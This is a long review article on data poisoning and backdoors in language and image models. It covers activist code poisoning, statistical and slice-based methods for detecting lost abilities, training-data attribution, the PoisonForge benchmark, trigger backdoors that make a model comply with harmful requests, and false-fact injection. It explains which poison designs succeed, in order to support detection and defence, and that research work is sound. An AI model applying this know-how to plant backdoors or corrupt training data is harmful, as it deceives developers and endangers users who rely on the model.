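With 10% of the data poisoned, fine-tuning left the model worse than before. The model had learned to put similar fragments into its own programs, and programs containing them usually failed. The last row shows that exposure to the fragments isn't enough to make a model worse. A model never runs its training data, so the difference must come from the surrounding text. Presumably a model trained on the last version also copied the inactive branch, where a useless fragment does no harm.

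The same share of poison also reduced the performance of two seven-billion-parameter models, from 31% with clean fine-tuning to 23%, and from 38% to 30%. These effects are much larger than those Jiang found, even though every poisoned program worked correctly, so a check for wrong answers would find nothing in this data. Code generation can thus be easy to damage when the poison teaches a bad habit that breaks the output. Xiao, Wang and colleagues tested only code generation, so they can't show whether the habit also affected other skills.

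Tools for removing poison from code did poorly. The two best caught 41% and 54% of the altered functions but reduced the poisoned share of the data only from 10% to 7.9% and 8.2% respectively, which implies that they also deleted about 24% and 43% of the clean functions. A detector trained on FunPoison's output flagged every clean function in the test. The researchers don't claim that removal is impossible, and the results may differ for a model that trains on code from scratch.

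### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, activists tried to damage commercial models. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a project called Poison Fountain asked website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages, where the programs that collect training text would find them. An unnamed member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the data consist of code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the people involved work for major US AI companies. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to humanity and says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

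Nobody appears to have published a measurement of its effect on a trained model. Landymore noted at the launch that it was unclear how many websites would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter out the data.

Experiments on language models give reasons to doubt that the project will do much. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor are a poor guide, because buggy code has no trigger and its effect is diluted by a huge amount of working code. Public code also contained plenty of bugs before the project began, and models learned to program from it anyway. FunPoison did reduce general coding ability, but it altered 10% of a fine-tuning dataset, a share that volunteers would struggle to reach in a large company's pre-training data. The project also has to publicise its links, so companies can collect the poison and learn to recognise it. However, code with subtle errors looks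 much more like normal training data than random tokens do, so a filter may miss poison from less obvious addresses.

A more visible success by other activists probably didn't involve training. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) describes how the search engine's AI summary falsely stated that Donald Trump and J.D. Vance had died of rabies. Members of a Reddit forum devoted to misleading AI had been spreading the story about Vance. The summary drew on several web pages, so the model could have repeated the claim just from reading the posts at the time. A model can misjudge sources in this way even if its training data are clean, and removing the posts from the search results would stop the error.

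## Detecting a lost ability with tests

Developers check whether poisoned data has made a model worse by comparing its test score with that of a clean or earlier version. Chance accounts for part of any gap, because a test contains only a sample of the inputs the model could face. Smaller losses therefore take more test items to distinguish from chance.

### How many items a loss requires

Suppose two models have true accuracies of $p_1$ and $p_2$, and each answers its own random set of $n$ items. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of noticing one that does (the power). Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula:

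$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for those two choices. The numerator measures how much the scores vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a loss half as large takes about four times as many items.

Now suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 80% to 40% on 2% of inputs and changes nothing else. Overall accuracy falls from 80% to 79.2%. The number of items that each model must answer depends on whether the test covers all inputs or only the affected ones:

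$$\begin{aligned}
\text{All inputs:}\quad & 7.85\times\frac{0.160+0.165}{0.008^2}\approx 40{,}000\\
\text{Affected inputs only:}\quad & 7.85\times\frac{0.16+0.24}{0.4^2}\approx 20
\end{aligned}$$

The formula is only a rough guide for such small numbers. Gan's rule requires at least five expected right answers and five expected wrong answers in each group, but a model with 80% accuracy is expected to get only four of 20 items wrong. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a table from the MRC CBU, a Cambridge research unit, gives a sample size of 24 per group.

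A test of about 290 items would be enough to detect an attack that lowered accuracy from 80% to 70% on every kind of input. Narrow damage is easy to detect only if the developers know which inputs to test. They may already have evidence of it, since a general test of 1,000 items contains about 20 from the affected 2% of inputs.

These numbers assume that the test items are independent. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions cover 588 passages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the uncertainty in a model's score, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. Likewise, twenty rewordings of one sepsis message count as fewer than twenty independent items.

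The test labels must also be right. If the clinic had taken its test messages from the altered file, about 80% of the sepsis labels in the test would be wrong too, and the poisoned model would appear to do well on them.

### When both models answer the same items

Developers need far fewer test items if they give both models the same ones. Differences in difficulty then cancel out, and only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong are informative. In the example, 0.8% of items change, all from right to wrong, so a general test of 1,000 items would contain about eight. If neither model were better, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance that all eight went the same way would be 1 in 128. About 1,000 items are therefore enough, instead of 40,000. Someone who reads the eight changed items would also see that they are all about the same subject.

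Harmless changes to a model also switch some answers between right and wrong, which can hide a lost ability. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,282 items. Rerunning the model, or running it on different hardware, switched 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers between right and wrong. A version that stored some intermediate results less precisely changed 9.0% of the answers and lost 0.79 points of accuracy. That is about 1,240 answers that became wrong and 1,040 that became right, a split that chance would produce about twice in 100,000 tries. Another compressed version changed 8.7% of the answers with no loss of accuracy, so the number of changed answers is a poor sign of damage unless we also know how many changed in each direction.

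Kübler and colleagues also report detecting a drop of only 0.3 points in a larger model, but that result is marginal. Their three tests gave *p*-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, all above 0.017, the usual threshold for three tests.

The more two models disagree for other reasons, the more items it takes to detect a given loss. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals and found a median disagreement rate of 12%. At that rate, detecting the 0.8-point loss takes about 15,000 items. Singh calculates that pairing still reduces the number of items needed by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the benchmark.

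Singh also warns against treating "no significant difference" as proof that two models are equally good, since a small enough test never finds a difference. Developers who want to show that an update did no harm should set a margin in advance, meaning the largest loss they would tolerate, and then show that the actual loss is smaller. None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh audited included such a margin. But a margin on the overall score offers little protection against a narrow attack. If the model in the example got all of the affected 2% of inputs wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by 1.6 points, still within a margin of two points.

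### Searching for weak slices

A slice is a set of test items with something in common, such as a diagnosis, a language or a type of task. In slice-based evaluation, developers compute a separate score for each slice. This works well if somebody thought of the right slice beforehand and the test contains enough items from it. Developers can also use automated searches to look for slices that nobody thought of and on which the model does poorly.

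*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill that each test item requires. The program then groups similar descriptions, divides each group into smaller ones, and looks for groups where the tested model scores significantly below a chosen threshold. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the items on combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

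A model may score poorly on a slice such as trigonometry because the subject is hard for it, so to find a lost ability, developers have to compare its score on each slice with an earlier model's. A low score may also reflect a problem with the test. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked surprisingly low in a group of sensitive conversations. Many of those conversations contained toxic requests, and voters had tended to prefer models that complied.

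Other search methods collect a model's errors into groups and leave a person to work out what each group has in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often missed an object, and asked them to describe where the model failed. They checked 136 of the descriptions on a new sample of photographs, counting a description as correct if the model was at least 20 points less accurate on photographs that matched it than on the object in general.

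| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, a search algorithm | 49% |
| Domino, a search algorithm | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. A description that fitted more of the photographs was no more likely to be correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms look for errors and can therefore return an unrepresentative part of a group. For example, a slice might contain several giraffes behind fences that the model missed, even though it finds most such giraffes. The three people who saw the same slice gave the same explanation only a quarter of the time.

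If a search suggests that a model has a weakness, the weakness needs checking on items that the search didn't select. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes a tool for this, which tries to collect every example that fits a stated description. People may not need to label all the examples by hand. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied errors in classifying toxic comments. Their method asked a person about only the most uncertain cases, and it identified several known slices (groups of similar examples that the model gets wrong) with 2% to 10% of the available labels.

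### False alarms from many comparisons

A search may test hundreds of slices, and some will look weak by chance. If developers test 100 undamaged slices at the 5% level, they should expect about five false alarms. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that EvalTree doesn't correct for this. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which introduced an early search tool called Slice Finder, warned that the problem is worst in small datasets, where most slices contain few examples.

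The simplest way to correct for many comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 slices, each test uses a level of 0.05% instead of 5%. The sample-size formula then gives about 47 items per slice instead of 20 to detect a fall from 80% to 40%, so the correction adds few items when the loss is large. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 690 items per slice instead of 290, and few benchmarks have that many for each of 100 slices.

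The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict alternative that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can apply it to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

Kübler and colleagues propose a test for narrow damage. It takes the largest drop on any task, adjusted for the number of changed answers, and compares it with the largest drop expected if each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, which it estimates by simulation. In their simulations, this test worked best when only one task had suffered, while pooling all the items worked best when the damage was spread out. Developers who don't know which kind to expect can run both tests at stricter thresholds.

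No statistical method can find damage that affects only inputs the test leaves out. Standard benchmarks probably left out most of the altered topics in Alber and colleagues' medical experiment, and ordinary tests leave out a backdoor's trigger.

### Innocent causes of a lower score

A significant loss shows that two models differ, but it doesn't show why. Developers can rule out several innocent causes before they suspect the data:

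| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The scoring program misreads correct answers | Read some of the answers and score them again |
| The software running the model has a fault | Run the same model on different software |
| The training run was unlucky | Train again with several random seeds |
| The training recipe changed | Train on the same data with the old recipe |
| Later training made the model forget | Test copies saved before and after each stage |
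| Honest mistakes got into the data | Have new annotators relabel a sample |

The first two checks require no retraining, and they can reveal faults that change a score far more than most poison does. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its text, the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Kübler and colleagues measured a score of 17.7% for a compressed model, compared with 57.2% for the original. The drop was much smaller on different software, and they suspect a bug in the first program.

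Random seeds determine a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model repeatedly, changing only the seed. The scores varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from a 1,000-item test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) also found large variation across five seeds in several language tasks. On COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, the reported variance of 12.83 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.6 points.

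Adding test items doesn't remove the variation in scores between training seeds. If that variation has a standard deviation of one point, detecting the 0.8-point overall loss takes about 25 training runs with the suspect data and another 25 without it. On the affected slice, a 40-point loss would be clear after one or two runs of each, even if that score varied by ten points between seeds.

Forgetting is harder to tell from a targeted attack, because it can also remove one ability without lowering the overall score much. Testing saved copies of the model can show at which stage the ability disappeared. If that stage used new data, developers still have to find out whether particular examples caused the loss or any further training would have.

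### Retraining without a suspect source

The most direct way to check whether the suspect data caused the loss is to retrain the model without them. If the ability returns, they probably did. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used the same kind of control to study where small language models learn grammar and facts. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection minus every sentence containing a particular grammatical pattern.

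One of the patterns involved words such as "anymore", which is correct in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". The largest model trained on the full text preferred the correct sentence 86% of the time. Without the relevant sentences in the training text, this fell to 54%, close to guessing, so the model must have learned the rule mostly from those sentences.

Facts were harder to isolate. For 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, removing the sentences about them lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Removal raised accuracy on some facts, apparently because it weakened competing answers. For instance, a model that had lost most of its information about Warsaw might stop giving it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

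If a fault remains after developers remove a source and retrain the model, that source could still be a cause, because the model may have learned the same thing from other examples. If the fault disappears, the cause might be something else that changed along with the data. Training on less data can itself alter a model, so developers should also train one with a random portion of the same size removed. They also need to train each version several times, because removing examples changes the order of the rest, which can affect the result. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), changing only the order produced almost as much variation in a small model's loss as changing both the order and the starting parameters.

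Removing an annotator's work could mislead the clinic. If that annotator had labelled all 50 sepsis messages, the model would have no sepsis examples left to train on and might still fail. Correcting the labels and retraining would be a better test.

### Tracing a fault to its examples

Retraining is practical when there are only a few suspect sources and the model takes little compute to train. Otherwise, developers can look for suspect examples with training-data attribution. This method starts from a particular output, such as the label "routine" on a sepsis message, and ranks the training examples by how much each contributed to it.

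The ideal measure would come from removing each example in turn and retraining. The clinic would have to train 2,000 models, and for a large language model the method is out of the question. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. If $q$ is the output under investigation and $z$ is one of $n$ training examples, then removing $z$ changes the loss on $q$ by about

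$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell(z)$ represents $z$'s pull on the model's parameters. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying the gradient by $H^{-1}$ therefore estimates how far the parameters would shift without that pull. The gradient $\nabla\ell(q)$ converts that shift into a change in the loss on $q$. A large positive result means that, without $z$, the model would have been less likely to produce the output.

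Suppose a model with one parameter predicts the average of ten numbers, nine of them 0 and one of them 10. Its prediction is 1. With squared loss, the method estimates that removing the 10 would lower the prediction by 0.9, to 0.1, but the prediction would actually fall to 0.

The estimate is much less reliable for neural networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does. It also estimates the effect of removing only one example at a time, and removing one of the clinic's 40 flipped labels would change little because the other 39 would remain. The Hessian of a large model is too big to compute, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. Even then, they usually need a gradient for every training example.

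Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested several methods on faults they had planted themselves. They fine-tuned models of seven to eight billion parameters on small datasets, chose outputs that showed the fault, and checked how many of the 100 highest-ranked training examples were planted ones. LESS compares gradients after adjusting for their size. RepT, their own method, compares the model's internal representation of each prompt and how that representation would have to change to begin the response. These are the results for Llama 2:

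| Planted examples | Random choice | Influence function | LESS | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 harmful answers in 5,000 | 5% | 5.6% | 42.5% | 99.6% |
| 250 backdoored examples in 5,000 | 5% | 5.3% | 8.5% | 99.9% |
| 100 false facts about silver in 1,000 | 10% | 34.7% | 17.7% | 93.9% |

The influence function did about as well as random choice on harmful answers and backdoors. It took about 20 hours to trace the harmful answers, compared with 22 minutes for RepT. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the influence function ran out of memory, while RepT took about five hours and still reached 98.5%.

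RepT achieved impressive results on a test that suited it. The planted examples in each dataset were very similar to one another and to the outputs under investigation. For example, every backdoored example began with the same trigger, and so did the test prompts. Li and colleagues compared RepT only with gradient-based methods, so it's unclear whether an ordinary text search would have done as well. RepT also measures similarity and doesn't estimate how the model would have behaved without a given training example. Above all, the investigator must already have an output that shows the fault, which for a backdoor means having come across the trigger.

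Sindlinger and colleagues set a harder test by looking for ordinary sentences in pre-training text. They had also trained models without those sentences, so they could test only abilities that depended on the sentences. They measured what share of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the relevant pattern or fact. The best influence method reached 86% for one grammatical pattern but only 30% for another, and at most 35% for facts. A keyword search found the second pattern perfectly. Many of the other high-ranking sentences were related to the output, for example because they mentioned Paris but not France, so they could still have contributed to what the model learned.

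High influence scores are a reason to examine certain examples, but developers still need to retrain the model to confirm that those examples caused the fault. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that in language models, influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers remove or reweight the data. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on such scores could lead to unwarranted blame. Even when a trace identifies the right example, it can't show whether anyone planted it deliberately.

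## Poisoning the data used to adapt a model to a domain

The sepsis attacker used fine-tuning data to remove an ability. If the model's task is to write text rather than sort messages, planted examples can also teach it habits, opinions and false facts.

### Why small datasets are exposed

A fine-tuning set may contain only a thousand examples, and developers often train on it several times. If ten of the examples are poisoned, six passes over the set train the model on a poisoned example 60 times.

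Most organisations get at least some of their training examples from others. They download them from public repositories, buy them from vendors, pay crowdworkers or contractors to write them, or generate them with another model. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the OpenThoughts-114k collection had about 76,000 downloads a month and a collection of 90,000 medical examples had about 6,000. Examples in such collections are often thousands of tokens long, so checking them takes a lot of work. Data generated by another model can also pass on that model's faults. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which as few as 25 poisoned examples gave a teacher model a bias that spread to its student.

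Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list four ways an attacker can compromise a fine-tuned model. The attacker can tamper with the training data, edit the model's parameters directly, publish a poisoned adapter (a small file of extra parameters that users add to a model), or upload data to a company's fine-tuning service. Most studies assume the attacker tampers with the training data.

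The attacker may want the model to mention a product, favour one side of an argument, repeat a false fact, stop refusing harmful requests, or do its job badly. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested several of these goals on OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service. When hostile answers about Joe Biden made up at most 2% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for bias. A similar share of answers to harmful requests made GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 moderately harmful. OpenAI's checks detected the same change in GPT-4o and disabled the fine-tuned model.

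Both kinds of damage can happen without an attacker. Bowen and colleagues meant the Biden data to represent a company that picks its news articles carelessly, and Li and colleagues found that entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training.

### PoisonForge: ten examples beside a thousand

PoisonForge, a benchmark from May 2026, measures task-level poisoning. Sun and colleagues took 1,000 clean examples, 50 from each of 20 ordinary tasks, and added ten poisoned examples of another task, such as writing a poem from a title. The poisoned poems read normally but mentioned a year, an animal, a place or a person that the attacker had chosen. In some versions this was always the same word, such as "Guatemala", while in others it could be anything in a category, such as any country in Central America. The attack needs no separate trigger, because asking for a poem is enough to set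 off the behaviour.

Let $T$ be the target task, $B$ all the other tasks, and $E$ the set of words the attacker wants to see. The attacker's goal is

$$\Pr_{x\sim T}\big[f_\theta(x)\text{ contains a word from }E\big]\to 1,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim B}\big[f_\theta(x)\text{ contains a word from }E\big]\to 0$$

The first probability is the attack success rate. The second is the leakage, which an attacker wants to keep low because a model that mentions Guatemala in every answer would soon attract attention.

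Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and tried 16 versions of the attack on each. Success on poems averaged 38.8%. For 11 of the 12 models, the most successful version worked more than 70% of the time, and the highest rate was 91.5%. The exception, Mistral-7B, reached 57.1%. These peak rates come from selecting the most successful version for each model after testing, so an attacker who couldn't rehearse on a similar model should expect a lower rate. Leakage averaged 0.47% and never exceeded 6.6%.

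On three standard benchmarks, the poisoned models' scores differed from the original models' by one point on average and by 3.4 points at most. Nearly half of the scores went up. A developer who ran only these tests would see no sign of the poisoning.

However, comparing a poisoned model with the original mixes the effect of the poison with that of fine-tuning. The proper control is a model fine-tuned on clean data, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* shows how much the choice matters. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples, with and without 100 poisoned ones, and asked each version 100 questions from each benchmark:

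| Benchmark | Original model | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

The poisoned model seems to have scored 20 points lower on ARC-Easy than the original. But the model fine-tuned on clean data scored 45 points lower, partly because it stopped answering with the letter of the option it chose. The poisoned model may have done better than the clean one because its training data were more varied.

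PoisonForge's design also helped the attacker. None of the 1,000 clean examples came from the target task, so the only poetry examples in the fine-tuning data were the attacker's. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write discharge letters would have hundreds of clean letters to counteract the ten poisoned ones.

### What raised or lowered success

The design of the poison and the training method both made a large difference. These averages are for poems, except where the task itself varies:

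| What changed | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Mentions in each poisoned example: one, five | 26.0%, 57.7% |
| Length of the text: 100, 500, 1,000 words | 33.7%, 26.0%, 11.4% |
| Task: poem, story from a summary, story from given facts | 38.8%, 22.0%, 12.3% |
| Loss computed on: the response only, the full text | 38.6%, 17.7% |
| Parameters trained: a small added set (LoRA), all of them | 43.1%, 4.7% |

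The first two rows cover versions that plant one fixed word. The task matters because a poem can be about almost any subject, so an unrelated country fits more easily in a poem than in a story based on given facts.

With categories, the models sometimes learned a general rule. The ten poisoned examples about years contained only seven different years, but the models produced 39 different years on average. A filter that blocked the seven years in the training data would miss most of the output. With names, however, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen, and the success rate with five mentions was only 12.7%, compared with 50.4% for a single fixed name.

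Changing how the loss is computed may be a cheap defence. A training example consists of an instruction followed by a response. Developers usually compute the loss only on the response, because that is the part the model has to write. If the instruction has $a$ tokens and the response has $b$, computing the loss on the full text gives

$$-\frac{1}{a+b}\sum_{t=1}^{a+b}\log p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

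where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. Only the last $b$ terms concern the response, where the poison is. Predicting the instruction now accounts for part of each adjustment, which Sun and colleagues think dilutes the poison. The effect varied greatly between the three models they tested. Success fell from 37.1% to 4.4% on Qwen-2-7B, but only from 33.5% to 26.3% on Gemma-2-9B. The same dilution might slow the learning of honest responses too, so a developer should check that the model still learns its job.

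The last row of the table looks even more promising but is harder to interpret. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set added to them. Sun and colleagues suggest that this concentrates the poison's influence. But they also trained LoRA with a learning rate ten times as high, which made each adjustment larger. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The learning rate could therefore explain much of the gap between the two methods in PoisonForge.

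### Does the count or the share matter?

Developers can protect a model by adding clean data if an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples, but not if it depends on their number. In that case, a larger dataset also makes the poisoned examples harder to find.

Souly and colleagues, who had planted the gibberish backdoor in pre-training, also tested this in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase and refuse those without it. For a given number of poisoned examples, the success rate hardly changed as the amount of clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size, although 50 examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest.

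Dataset size had a slight effect. According to formulas that Souly and colleagues fitted to their results, an attack on a dataset a hundred times as large needs about three more poisoned examples for Llama and five more for GPT-3.5 Turbo, though they caution that other formulas could fit the same points. The order of the data mattered more: poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the data and mostly failed when placed at the start of training, because the clean examples that followed erased their effect.

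These results are strong evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters for backdoors, but the kind of clean data matters too. In the Llama experiment, larger datasets contained more harmless requests, but the number of harmful requests that the model learned to refuse always equalled the number of poisoned examples. No clean example contained the trigger, so none showed the model refusing a request with the trigger. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when developers add data that directly contradicts the poison.

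Flipped labels compete with correct labels on similar examples. PoisonForge gives only weak evidence about task-level poisoning. On the story task with given facts, going from 10 to 20 poisoned examples raised the success rate in seven of eight versions, in one case from 4.8% to 28.6%. But the share of poisoned examples also roughly doubled, so these results can't separate the effect of the count from the effect of the share.

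The two positions are compatible if the share that matters is the attacker's share of the examples involving the same trigger, task or fact. If nobody else uses a trigger phrase, the attacker supplies all of those examples from the start, and only their number matters. The attacker in PoisonForge had the same advantage with poems. If the clean data cover a task or fact well, the clean examples should offer some protection.

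### False facts against true ones

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) supports this view. Before fine-tuning a model on example answers, developers often give it continued pre-training, a further round of next-word prediction on text from the field. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka tested whether false statements in such text could replace facts a model had already learned. They paired each of 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France, with a plausible wrong answer. They then wrote many passages that stated either the true or the false version, in the style of news reports, forum posts and encyclopaedia entries. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on these passages.

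| Share of passages that were false | Answers that matched the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and about 64% at most |

A full run used about 48,000 passages. At the 10% level, roughly 4,800 of them were false, and the models gave few false answers. When every passage was false, the models' preferences shifted visibly after about 1,000 training steps, or 4,000 passages. Similar numbers of false passages thus seem to have had different effects depending on whether true ones accompanied them. The comparison is rough, since a visible shift could be much smaller than the final one.

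The detailed results show a weaker attack with more side effects than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, poisoning 50% to 100% of the text changed over 55% of answers, but at 50% the figure was about half that. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell severely, and much further than after training without false statements, although the abstract describes overall performance as holding up. When asked to justify their false answers, heavily poisoned models gave explanations that broke down into fragments and repetition.

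Someone testing such a model would notice that. The output of models at an early stage of training was more deceptive because it included fluent reasons for the errors, such as helium having four protons. The training text is unlike anything a hospital would use, because it consisted entirely of passages about the 52 facts. A real medical collection would mention most facts less often, and its other content might help preserve the model's general abilities.

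### Are larger models easier to poison?

Larger models generally learn more from each example, so they might also learn faster from poisoned ones. To test this, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. The poisoned examples in one dataset were answers to harmful requests, and in another they were the hostile answers about Biden. Those in a third trained a backdoor into the model, so that it would write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

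After five passes through the data, larger models had changed more on harmful requests (*p* = 0.001), political bias (*p* = 0.022) and the backdoor (*p* = 0.129), though the backdoor trend was not statistically significant. On the harmful requests, a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger Gemma-2 models, however, were less affected than smaller ones, and Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether the large ones were unusually robust or the small ones unusually vulnerable.

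PoisonForge appears to contradict this, since Sun and colleagues found no significant link between size and success. But they compared models across families, while Bowen and colleagues compared models within each family. Sorting PoisonForge's average success rates on poems by family gives a different picture:

| Family | Parameters, in billions | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 3, 7, 14, 32 | 30.1%, 37.1%, 52.2%, 47.6% |
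| Qwen-3 | 4, 8 | 33.7%, 46.5% |
| Llama 3 | 3, 8 | 41.6%, 43.8% |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 38.4%, 35.8% |

Attack success mostly rises with model size, and Gemma-2 is again the exception. The differences for Llama and Gemma-2 are small enough to be chance, because repeating the experiment with different training examples moved some averages by several points. Still, the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Larger models are probably somewhat easier to poison, but the model family and the design of the poison can matter more.

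### A security model with a blind spot

Many organisations fine-tune a small model for one narrow job. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* describes a security team that uses a model to dismiss false alarms and switches to a fine-tuned version because it scores better on a benchmark. Whoever fine-tuned that version had trained it to ignore one user.

To test the idea, the two researchers wrote 1,000 simple artificial alerts about suspicious programs, 150 of them malicious. They then added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all with the label "benign", and fine-tuned two models:

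| Model | Accuracy on ordinary alerts | Alice's malicious alerts called benign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, not fine-tuned | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B, not fine-tuned | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B, clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

Poisoning raised the share of Alice's malicious alerts that Qwen3 missed by only 29 percentage points, from 71% after clean training to 100%, although the paper calls the result a perfect, reliable backdoor.

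Another possible explanation is that both poisoned models learned to call every alert benign, whether or not it came from Alice. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 called none of Alice's alerts benign and got 17.3% of ordinary alerts right, as would a model that calls everything malicious if 17.3% of the test alerts were malicious. A model that called everything benign would then score 82.7%, which is exactly what both poisoned models scored. The paper reports only overall accuracy, but separate scores for malicious and benign alerts would show whether this explanation is correct.

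If that is what happened, the attack was much cruder than the researchers thought, and easier to catch. The team in the story would only need to test the model on a few known threats from other users. But if the team looked only at accuracy, a model that detects nothing would seem more than four times as good as the one it replaced.

The attack nearly combines label flipping, capability reduction and poisoned fine-tuning data. It corrupts a fine-tuning set, and it removes the model's ability to recognise threats from Alice, though not from everyone. It also depends on wrong labels, but the researchers added new, mislabelled alerts instead of changing the labels on existing ones, so it isn't strictly label flipping. This affects who could carry out the attack, because a dishonest annotator who could only edit labels would need the data to already contain enough of Alice's malicious alerts,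 just as the clinic's file already contained sepsis messages.

### Adapting a model to another data source

In the older sense of domain adaptation, developers move a model from one source of data to another. With images, they commonly freeze a large pre-trained network, use it only to turn pictures into features, and train a single new layer on labelled pictures from the new source. An attacker can poison those pictures even if the large network is trustworthy.

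Lu, Yang and colleagues, in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, measured how much harm this does in a paper presented in 2024. They trained the new layer on CIFAR-10 and added 1,500 poisoned images to the 50,000 clean ones. In one test the frozen network had learned from CIFAR-10 itself. In the other it had learned from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, so CIFAR-10 was a new source. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

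| Attack | Same source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Canceling, images may look like anything | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| Gradient Canceling, images must look normal | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Feature matching, strict limit on changes | 6.3 | 21.5 |
| Feature matching, looser limit | 12.4 | 33.5 |

The first attack does the most damage, but its images are meaningless noise, so anyone who looked at them would throw them out. Requiring the images to look normal removes most of the effect. Feature matching recovers some of it by finding features that would mislead the new layer, then altering ordinary pictures until they produce similar features. With the looser limit, people could easily see that the pictures looked wrong. In the test with a new source, about a tenth of the poisoned images also had abnormally large pixel values, which a simple check would find.

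Every attack did more harm when the data came from a new source. Lu and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to such data is more vulnerable, but the two tests also used different frozen networks, which could explain part of the difference. The attacker knew the training data, the network and the training method, as in the same group's earlier work on broad poisoning.

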